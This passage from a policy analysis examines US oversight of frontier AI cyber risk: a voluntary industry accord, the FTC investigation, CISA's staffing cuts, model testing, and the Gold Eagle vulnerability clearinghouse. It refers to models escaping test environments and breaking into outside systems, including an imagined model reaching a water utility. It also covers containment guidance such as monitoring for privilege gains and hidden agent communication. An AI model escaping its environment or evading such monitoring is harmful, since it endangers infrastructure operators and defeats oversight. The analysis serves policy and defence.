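3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The clause about hacking is clearly a response to the summer's incidents. But none of the four layers gives the government access to a model or requires a company to tell the government, the public or the victim when a model breaks into something. The auditor reports to the board. Officials therefore still depend on the CAISI agreements and the unpublished August framework for information about a model.

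No agency supervises the accord, and it has no penalties. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord also sets no standards for an auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require companies to publish the results. A company could hire an auditor for a narrow assignment, file a critical report with its board and still truthfully say it had complied.

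The choice of auditor is already contentious. Johnson reports complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, when they could hire established security firms. According to Eastland, Trump administration officials have distrusted many of the same reviewers because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. California passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, and these laws may supply the standards that the accord lacks.

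The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. This could help, because a developer that tightens its controls alone may fall behind its rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. But competitors that agree to take precautions together risk violating antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies cannot remove that risk by private agreement, but Congress could with an exemption like the one it gave companies that share cyber threat data.

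The companies had no deadlines for two months, until they agreed to some at a meeting with members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

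These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether xAI has hired an auditor. They require less of some signatories than of others, because Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to independent evaluators before they signed.

### The FTC's investigation

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". The FTC may give some of the companies' promises a firmer basis. On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed a broad investigation of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for unfair or deceptive practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the agency took the first steps in its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in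 July.

In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and for some of their marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators would need this material to compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law the day before.

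This route works much better for some promises than for others. The FTC could act if a signatory of the accord falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls. It would have a weaker case against a signatory that hired its auditor three months late and said so. When a model gains access to a city's website, nobody has deceived the city as a consumer, but the FTC can also pursue practices that are unfair without being misleading. The agency's independence is also open to question because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the White House meeting and helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force.

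### Guidance on testing and the missing standard for reports

On 16 October CyberScoop reported that CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had published guidance on isolating models under test. Johnson calls it the government's most detailed advice on the subject. Under the guidance, developers should put technical limits on what a test environment can reach, and use monitoring tools outside it to detect a model gaining access or privileges it should not have. They should also look for hidden communication between agents and decide in advance when to shut down a test. Senior executives who have been informed of the risks should decide whether to pause or restart a project.

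The agencies warn developers not to rely only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that the leading companies had come to depend almost entirely on AI for this work, because a test produces more data than people can read. The guidance is voluntary, and hiring people to read a sample would cost money and slow down testing.

Developers could still come under pressure to follow the government's published advice, even though it is voluntary. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent may ask whether it followed the advice, and an insurer or a federal purchasing office could require it to. NIST's cybersecurity framework spread among private companies partly in this way.

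The guidance for developers covers preventing an escape in more detail than responding to one. The administration's task force discussed incident-reporting standards in November, but CNA's list of milestones from the December meeting does not include such a standard. A standard would have to settle several questions that companies had to decide for themselves in the summer's cases.

Suppose Heron, the imagined model that finds flaws in pump controllers, leaves its test environment on 2 March 2027 and enters the control system of a real water utility. It changes nothing there, and an engineer notices the intrusion in the records on 10 May. A standard based on loss of control would require a report, but one based on damage would not. A 72-hour reporting limit might run from the intrusion in March or from its discovery in May. If it runs from discovery, the developer has less reason to read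 its records promptly. The utility needs to hear first, because it may have to check its pumps. CISA needs to know in case other utilities use the same controllers, and other developers need to hear if they use the same testing contractor.

AI companies need a way to share information about incidents. Irregular, the contractor involved in Meta's incident, said the error behind it was the same type as the one Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The banks' information-sharing centre could serve as a model.

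Aviation combines voluntary and compulsory reporting. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots about their own mistakes, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Airlines, however, must report accidents to federal investigators immediately. AI developers could similarly report near misses in confidence but be legally required to report any entry into an outside system. This would preserve the candour that supporters of voluntary rules value while preventing companies from keeping serious cases to themselves.

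Anthropic supports a binding duty to report. It has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to notify the department of certain imminent risks. Under the accord, an auditor who found the same risk would report it to the company's board instead.

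### What officials see and who decides

Supporters of voluntary commitments can fairly say that they give the government information it would otherwise lack. No federal statute lets CAISI demand an unreleased model, yet it has tested several. Anthropic told two organisations about break-ins they had not noticed, though nobody forced it to. Congress has passed no law requiring such reports, so without voluntary ones there may be none.

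Critics reply that the company still chooses what the government sees and when. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", Common Dreams reports. The critics' best evidence is that developers missed early signs for weeks or months, that developers' own staff decide which incidents are serious, and that, under the accord, bad news goes to the board.

Both descriptions are accurate, so the dispute is about what the companies leave out. If the undisclosed incidents are mostly harmless, voluntary reporting gives officials a fair picture with little burden. If companies tend to hold back the embarrassing or dangerous ones, officials may be worse off than with no reports, because they will think they know more than they do.

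The FTC's subpoenas could help show whether companies keep their voluntary commitments. Investigators can compare a company's internal list of incidents with the ones it announced, and see how serious the unannounced incidents were and how long the company took to announce the rest. The FTC keeps such files confidential during an investigation, but a formal complaint would reveal some of their contents, and the states' lawsuit against OpenAI might too.

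The AI Act requires developers to report incidents to European regulators, and those reports could also be compared with what companies tell the US government. If someone is allowed to see both, any incident that a company reported only in Europe would show what American officials are missing.

Meeting the accord's deadlines will be weaker evidence of good faith than it appears. Democrats take control of Congress in January and many of them want binding rules, so the companies have a strong reason to hire their auditors on time even if they don't take the promise seriously. It would be stronger evidence if an auditor found a serious fault in a model that was ready for sale, and the company delayed the launch and published the finding.

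## Can government do the work of leading?

Incident reports and early access to models are useful to the government only if officials can understand what they receive and act on it. To choose users, set terms or test models, agencies need skilled people and a clear assignment. They also need a way to get flaws repaired, because finding a flaw in a hospital's scanner protects nobody until the hospital installs a patch. The Trump administration caused most of the shortage of skilled people and has begun to reverse it. Slow repairs are an older problem, and AI companies with far more money haven't solved it either.

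### CISA after the cuts

CISA had about 3,400 employees when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and about 2,400 by December. Around 600 of those who left took a single buyout offer, and nearly all of the agency's senior officials also left, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

CISA started rebuilding its staff in 2026. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reported that in June the agency planned to hire 329 people for its most important posts. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, said that month that CISA probably needed about 600 more people and might take a year to hire them. By September, about 250 prospective recruits were waiting for security clearances. The White House has since said that more than 200 people have joined and that it expects over 400 more in the coming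 months. If departures have stopped, CISA now has roughly 2,600 employees, about three-quarters of the number it had at the start of 2025.

CISA's budget may soon shrink. Congress gave the agency about $2.9 billion for 2024. The administration's 2027 proposal would cut around $700 million, about a quarter of the 2024 budget, and some 900 jobs, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. Congress has not passed a 2027 budget, so the agency is running on temporary funding.

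The administration is recruiting about 600 people to CISA while it wants Congress to cut 900 jobs there. The two plans may be compatible if many of those 900 jobs are already vacant. But an analyst with another offer from a private security firm has reason to wonder how long a job at CISA would last.

CISA also lost people whom new recruits can't quickly replace. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that they included members of its red teams, who break into networks with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. Cybersecurity Dive adds that key AI security experts left. By February 2026 the agency had effectively closed the division that worked with businesses and with foreign, state and local governments, according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*. Organisations that used to call CISA were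 turning to consultants and industry alliances. Even Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, called it "a tough year for the agency".

In March 2026 a partial government shutdown put 60 per cent of CISA's remaining staff on furlough. Nick Andersen, the acting director, told a hearing that the agency could do little beyond responding to imminent threats, according to Semafor's *Hackers hit Patel email while cyber defenses weakened by shutdown*. That same month a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry claimed responsibility for an attack on Stryker, a medical device company, that wiped 200,000 devices and delayed surgeries. There is no evidence that a full-strength CISA would have prevented it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview shortly afterwards, so CISA was close to its weakest when the new models arrived.

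The administration justifies the cuts by arguing that CISA had drifted into policing speech through its work on misinformation, and should return to defending federal networks and working with infrastructure owners. A smaller agency that did those two jobs well would be defensible, but the red teams and the closed division were doing those jobs.

Andersen has insisted that CISA is ready to take a leading role in carrying out Trump's June order. In May, though, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cited two people who said the agency had played a secondary role in the government's response to Mythos. Andersen joined the early calls with technology companies, but one of the two people said he had little influence on what followed.

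### Testers in Washington and London

CAISI, which tests models by agreement with developers, has always been small. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It can also use national supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips. CAISI's current staff and computing power are harder to establish, but it has clearly had far fewer resources.

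Testers need computing power even for a closed model, which runs on its developer's machines, because a careful test takes many attempts. Mythos Preview completed the British institute's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. To distinguish a model with a 30 per cent success rate from one with a 40 per cent rate, testers would need hundreds of attempts with each, and each attempt is long and expensive. If the developer supplies the usage free, it also has some influence over how thorough the test can be. For an open model, testers have to find the computers to run it.

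The British institute's funding has made it competent, but it has no legal power to demand a model. It published results on Mythos Preview in the month the model was released. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and a bigger budget alone would not change that.

### Mythos without instructions

Agencies that did get Mythos Preview were unsure what they could do with it. In June, technology leaders at federal agencies complained privately that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had not properly briefed them on installing the model or scanning for flaws with it, Defense One reported. CISA, which had just received full access, also lacked clear parameters.

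Before using Anthropic's model to scan a benefits system for flaws, an official needs to know whether the agency may send its source code to the company's servers, and whether the model may test an exploit on the live system or only on a copy. The official also needs to know who else will see the list of flaws, which an attacker could use if they stole it, and whether the agency should report flaws in commercial products to the maker, CISA or the NSA. Without these answers, a cautious official won't use the model, and a bolder one may crash the system or leak the list.

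The complaints were anonymous and came from the first weeks, when ONCD was also dealing with Trump's new order and, soon afterwards, the release of GPT-5.6. ONCD is a small policy office, so its delay in producing a manual is understandable. It is harder to understand why CISA didn't write one, since it already issues binding instructions to the same agencies. Andersen told Federal News Network that a CISA directive issued that month asked agencies to weigh the risk of each flaw instead of rushing to apply every patch. That helps agencies decide what to fix first, but it doesn't answer the questions about using the model. Trump has since nominated Kirsten Davies to lead ONCD, so a new director may have to answer them.

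### The Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn Trump put a new group in charge of coordinating AI policy. ExecutiveGov traces the group to the executive order he signed on 29 September, but the full text of the order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not mention such a group. The order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a legal definition. It attached no powers, staff or money to the new name. The definition could matter more if Congress adopts it, since a law applies only to the models that fit its definition.

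Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media five days later. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

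The Force has 120 days, or until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do about them. It must also examine how companies report AI-related break-ins and how officials could respond better with the powers they already have, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). In his announcement, Trump also told it to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumer groups and religious organisations.

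Clayton gave the administration's main reason when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high." The administration also argues that too much regulation would weaken the United States against China, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* An intelligence chief is a sensible choice for that purpose because he knows more than most officials about what China can do. Clayton also helped set up the cybersecurity practice at his old law firm. A small group that answers directly to the president might settle disputes between departments faster than the agencies did in June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told OpenAI that it needed approval from more of them.

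The members also bring the powers and experience of their own jobs. Ferguson's agency is investigating the large developers. Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and then wrote the memo calling it a security risk, so the company may be reluctant to confide in him. Kupor can hire people, and his office's Tech Force has recruited nearly 500 engineers from the private sector. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that he came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. None of the four runs an agency that works day to day with water utilities or hospitals.

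CISA already works with infrastructure operators, but it had no visible part in the plan. Geller (2026) pointed out its absence in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, the day after Trump's announcement. Four weeks later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the Force. Experts warned that without the agency the group could struggle to work with operators, according to Geller (2026) in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. The worry is reasonable, because the manager of a small utility may have met one of CISA's regional advisers and let the agency scan the utility's systems for free. That manager has probably never dealt with the Director of National Intelligence, and might hesitate to show an intelligence official a list of weak points.

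CISA may be contributing in private, and it still plans to lead. In its new strategy, *CISA 2030*, the agency says it will lead national analysis and coordination to secure new technologies, including superintelligence, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026). CISA gave itself 180 days from the strategy's release in October to produce an implementation plan, which makes the plan due around April 2027, two or three months after the Force tells the president what the government should do.

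The overlap was already visible in November. On the 9th, CISA published a more detailed form for companies that voluntarily report cyber incidents, designed to help it connect attacks that look unrelated, MeriTalk reported. On the 12th, the Force discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*. An operator could reasonably be unsure which body to report to. CISA's mandatory reporting rule, which would partly settle this, was then under review at the White House.

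The Justice Department has a task force too. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it in a memo of 13 October and merged an earlier AI task force into it, according to ExecutiveGov. It coordinates criminal and civil cases against people who misuse advanced AI, sorts out overlapping investigations and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. When the task force asks, prosecutors are to notify it at the start of an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle.

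Prosecution deters some attackers, but it starts after the damage is done, and many who attack American infrastructure live in countries that won't extradite them. The task force may affect developers more through its guidance on how to judge a company's compliance programme. A developer whose model has broken into someone's network would want to show prosecutors that it had followed that guidance.

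### Gold Eagle

Choosing users and testing models are new tasks for the government, but coordinating repairs is closer to what it has done before. Section 2(d) of the June order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and CISA 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). That was 12 days late, though the White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse was already collecting and ranking flaws.

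The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with contributions from CISA and the Pentagon, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The choice of the Treasury is surprising because CISA already handles much of the government's work on software flaws. The Treasury has worked with banks on security since 1998, and large banks have the engineers to act on what Gold Eagle sends them. The Treasury has no such history with hospitals or water utilities, so CISA presumably has to reach them. The Pentagon contributes through the NSA, and a company deciding whether to report a flaw will consider that the NSA might prefer to keep it secret and use it for spying.

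Reports come in through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, a platform officials developed with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute's CERT Coordination Center has run a platform of the same name since 2020. If Gold Eagle is using a version of it, many software makers already know how it works.

The order describes what should happen to a report, and the steps resemble ordinary coordinated disclosure with an extra stage at the beginning:

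1. Gold Eagle coordinates the scanning. If Microsoft and three banks all point a model at the same open-source library, they will find many of the same flaws, and a volunteer maintainer will get four reports of each.
2. It checks that a reported flaw is real. Officials said they would also use Mythos and other closed models to look for flaws themselves.
3. It ranks the real flaws, so that a serious one in widely used software goes ahead of a minor one in a program that hardly anybody runs.
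4. It coordinates the repair with whoever maintains the software, and helps to get the patch to the people who need it.

Gold Eagle can do much of the first three steps with its own staff and partners, but the fourth depends on people who don't work for it. The order based the clearinghouse on "voluntary collaboration", and the administration says the clearinghouse runs on existing authorities, so it can't make a manufacturer write a patch or a hospital install one.

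It also depends on companies being willing to report. The 2015 information-sharing law gives companies legal protection when they share information about security vulnerabilities. If the law expires on 11 December, a manufacturer's lawyers may tell it not to share a newly found flaw until Congress acts.

Even with the law in place, a company has to work out how to use Gold Eagle. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* raises questions about who has the authority to report a flaw, whether a report gives up legal privilege, and how the new route fits with existing programmes such as NIST's vulnerability database. A manufacturer with two security staff will not want to report the same flaw separately to several programmes.

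Outsiders have little evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House gave no count of flaws received or patches issued when it launched the clearinghouse, and there appear to have been no public figures since. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That more modest job is worth doing because, when thousands of flaws arrive at once, an operator with one free afternoon a month needs to know which can wait.

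### One flaw on its way to a water utility

Suppose that on the first day partners can use Heron, the imagined model from earlier sections, it finds a flaw in a pump controller. Anyone who can reach the controller over a network can use the flaw to stop the pump. A partner reports the flaw to Gold Eagle that evening. A utility that supplies a town of 3,000 people uses the controller. The dates below are invented but not unusual.

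| Date in 2027 | What happens | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Heron finds the flaw and the partner reports it | 0 |
| 29 March | An engineer obtains a controller and confirms the flaw | 28 |
| 31 March | Gold Eagle ranks the flaw as urgent and alerts the manufacturer | 30 |
| 14 June | The manufacturer publishes a patch | 105 |
| 20 July | The utility's outside contractor learns of the patch | 141 |
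| 9 November | The contractor installs it, once summer demand for water has fallen | 253 |

The first delay is validation, because a model can be wrong about a flaw and someone has to reproduce the flaw before asking a manufacturer to drop other work. Anthropic said in October that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, and described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic has since released a scanner that maintainers can request and whose results they sort themselves, and has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for all of them.

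This moves the work but does not reduce it. Daniel Stenberg maintains cURL, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices. He received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. He confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. Nineteen, more than half of those he analysed, were not vulnerabilities, and even Stenberg, one of the best-known maintainers in open source, had to spend time disproving them. An engineer checking a pump controller also needs the physical device, which may cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to arrive.

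The manufacturer's patch takes even longer. At the beginning of November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 5,276 valid, non-duplicate flaws, and maintainers had marked only 217 of them as fixed, about 4 per cent. Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since September, while the number of fixes rose by 15. The true rate is probably higher, because maintainers may not announce every repair, but the gap between flaws found and flaws fixed has clearly widened.

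Paid engineers can narrow the gap. In June, Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, started a project called Lightwell to repair open-source code for its business customers. It has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*. IBM and Red Hat say they have put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers behind the effort. The figures are the company's own, and a fix for a customer's version of a program is not quite the same as a fix by the original maintainer. Still, Red Hat, which pays people to write patches, reports nearly twice as many repairs as are listed in Anthropic's ledger.

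Gunnar Hellekson, who manages Lightwell, says that finding the bugs is "only half the battle" and that the harder part is backporting, which means rewriting a fix to work on an older version of a program that a customer can't easily replace. The manufacturer of the pump controller has to do the same for every model it has sold in the past 15 years or leave some customers without a patch. Lightwell's early users include Bank of America, JPMorganChase and Visa. The controller's manufacturer may have three programmers, and its customers can't pay IBM's prices.

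Once the patch exists, the remaining delay is in getting it installed at the utility. The utility has two operators, who know pumps and water chemistry, and a contractor who comes every few months to maintain its computers. The manufacturer's email about the patch may go to somebody who retired. Nobody is sure which version of the software each controller runs. To install the patch, the contractor must take the controller offline while an operator works the pump by hand. The utility doesn't want to risk this in August, when people are watering gardens and a failed update could empty the storage tank.

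A rural hospital has a similar problem with its only CT scanner. The maker may insist that its own technician install the patch, and while the scanner is off, an ambulance with a stroke patient has to drive on to the next town. The hospital has one advantage over the utility. Since 2023, makers seeking approval for new internet-connected medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for dealing with flaws found after sale, though most equipment already in hospitals is older than that rule.

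No comparable authority oversees cybersecurity at water utilities. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, but about four in five American community systems are smaller than that. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October.

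In the example, the utility is most exposed during the 148 days between the patch's release and its installation, because attackers can study the patch. Gold Eagle had the report for only the first 30 of the 253 days, so even if Gold Eagle did its work instantly, the town would still wait more than seven months.

CISA could save more time by telling the utility how to manage without the patch. Someone could disconnect the controller from the internet, or put it behind a device that accepts connections only from the operators' own computers, which might take an afternoon. CISA would have to give this advice privately, before the patch is ready, because a public warning in April would alert attackers to a flaw that nobody could yet repair. To do that, it would need to know who uses the controller and have people those users trust to call them.

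Some attacks don't need a new flaw. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Controllers of that make came with a default password, and this one was reachable from the internet. The staff switched to manual operation and the water kept running. Someone with a security checklist could have prevented the attack, and a frontier model would have added little to the authority's defence.

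### What Washington promised small operators

Section 2 of the June order gave CISA 30 days to release directives and guidance that would make it easier for "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" to get cybersecurity tools and services, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order also directed the budget office to look for grant money it could redirect, but only to applicants developing AI tools to detect vulnerabilities. The utility in the example needs somebody to install a patch, and the order identified no money for that.

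The clearest results so far are inside the government. CISA set its patching deadlines for federal agencies within days. It has also launched CI Fortify, a programme that helps infrastructure operators keep essential services going during a major disruption, according to IBTimes UK. That could help a utility install updates, because operators who have practised running the pumps by hand can keep them going while a controller is offline. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, mentioned pilot projects for rural hospitals in October. It is not clear that any small hospital or utility has received a frontier model through the government.

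That matters less than it sounds. A utility with two operators would get little from Mythos, because it doesn't have the controller's source code and couldn't fix the code if it did. The manufacturer could use the model, but a visit from someone who can help would be more useful to the utility. That part of the order may therefore be wise to include the phrase "where appropriate".

The government has put its advisers' visits to small operators in doubt. *CISA 2030* promises to equip the advisers in the agency's ten regional offices, the federal cyber staff a small operator is most likely to meet. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would save money by consolidating security advisers it calls redundant. The two documents could describe the same reorganisation, or the budget could remove people the strategy relies on.

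Under the administration, two information-sharing centres that serve state and local governments have also lost federal funding, CyberScoop reported in February. One of them, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, is now OpenAI's partner in a training pilot. The pilot is welcome, but OpenAI can end it at any time, and a town that learns to defend itself with OpenAI's product has some reason to keep buying it.

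### Weakness as an argument for company leadership

CISA's condition is, for now, a serious argument for leaving the work to developers. The agency took two months to get Mythos Preview and then had no instructions for it, so it does not look ready to decide who else should have it. In June, Mullin estimated that hiring enough staff could take a year. Anthropic put defenders' head start at 6 to 12 months, so it could run out just as the recruits arrive.

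The government's weakness is a poor argument about who should lead in the longer run, because it is largely the government's own doing. An industry source told Axios that instead of mending the roof in good weather, "we're choosing to punch holes in it". The administration let about a thousand people go in 2025, then decided in 2026 that it needed 600 more staff. Britain, with a much smaller economy, chose to fund a large testing institute. The $700 million that the White House wants to cut from CISA in 2027 is 70 times what Congress set aside for CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

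A later president could cut CISA's budget again, and no government salary will match what OpenAI pays. These are reasons to give the agency funding for several years at a time and more freedom over pay. The British institute pays its technical staff well above ordinary civil service rates and has recruited from the leading developers. But even if more funding allowed CISA to regain all its staff, it would still not know whether the Force, ONCD or the Treasury had the final say.

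The argument also assumes that companies are good at the parts of the job where government is weak. They are good at building models and finding flaws. But when it came to repair, Anthropic ran short of people to check its findings, as an agency might, and it has no more authority over a pump manufacturer than Gold Eagle does.

Small operators mostly lack somebody to do the work, and the government has solved that kind of problem before. Since 1980 the Agriculture Department has paid travelling technicians, known as circuit riders, to help rural water systems with leaks, treatment and bookkeeping. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed adding cybersecurity specialists to the programme. In April, a specialist could visit the town in the example and disconnect the controller, seven months before the contractor installs the patch.
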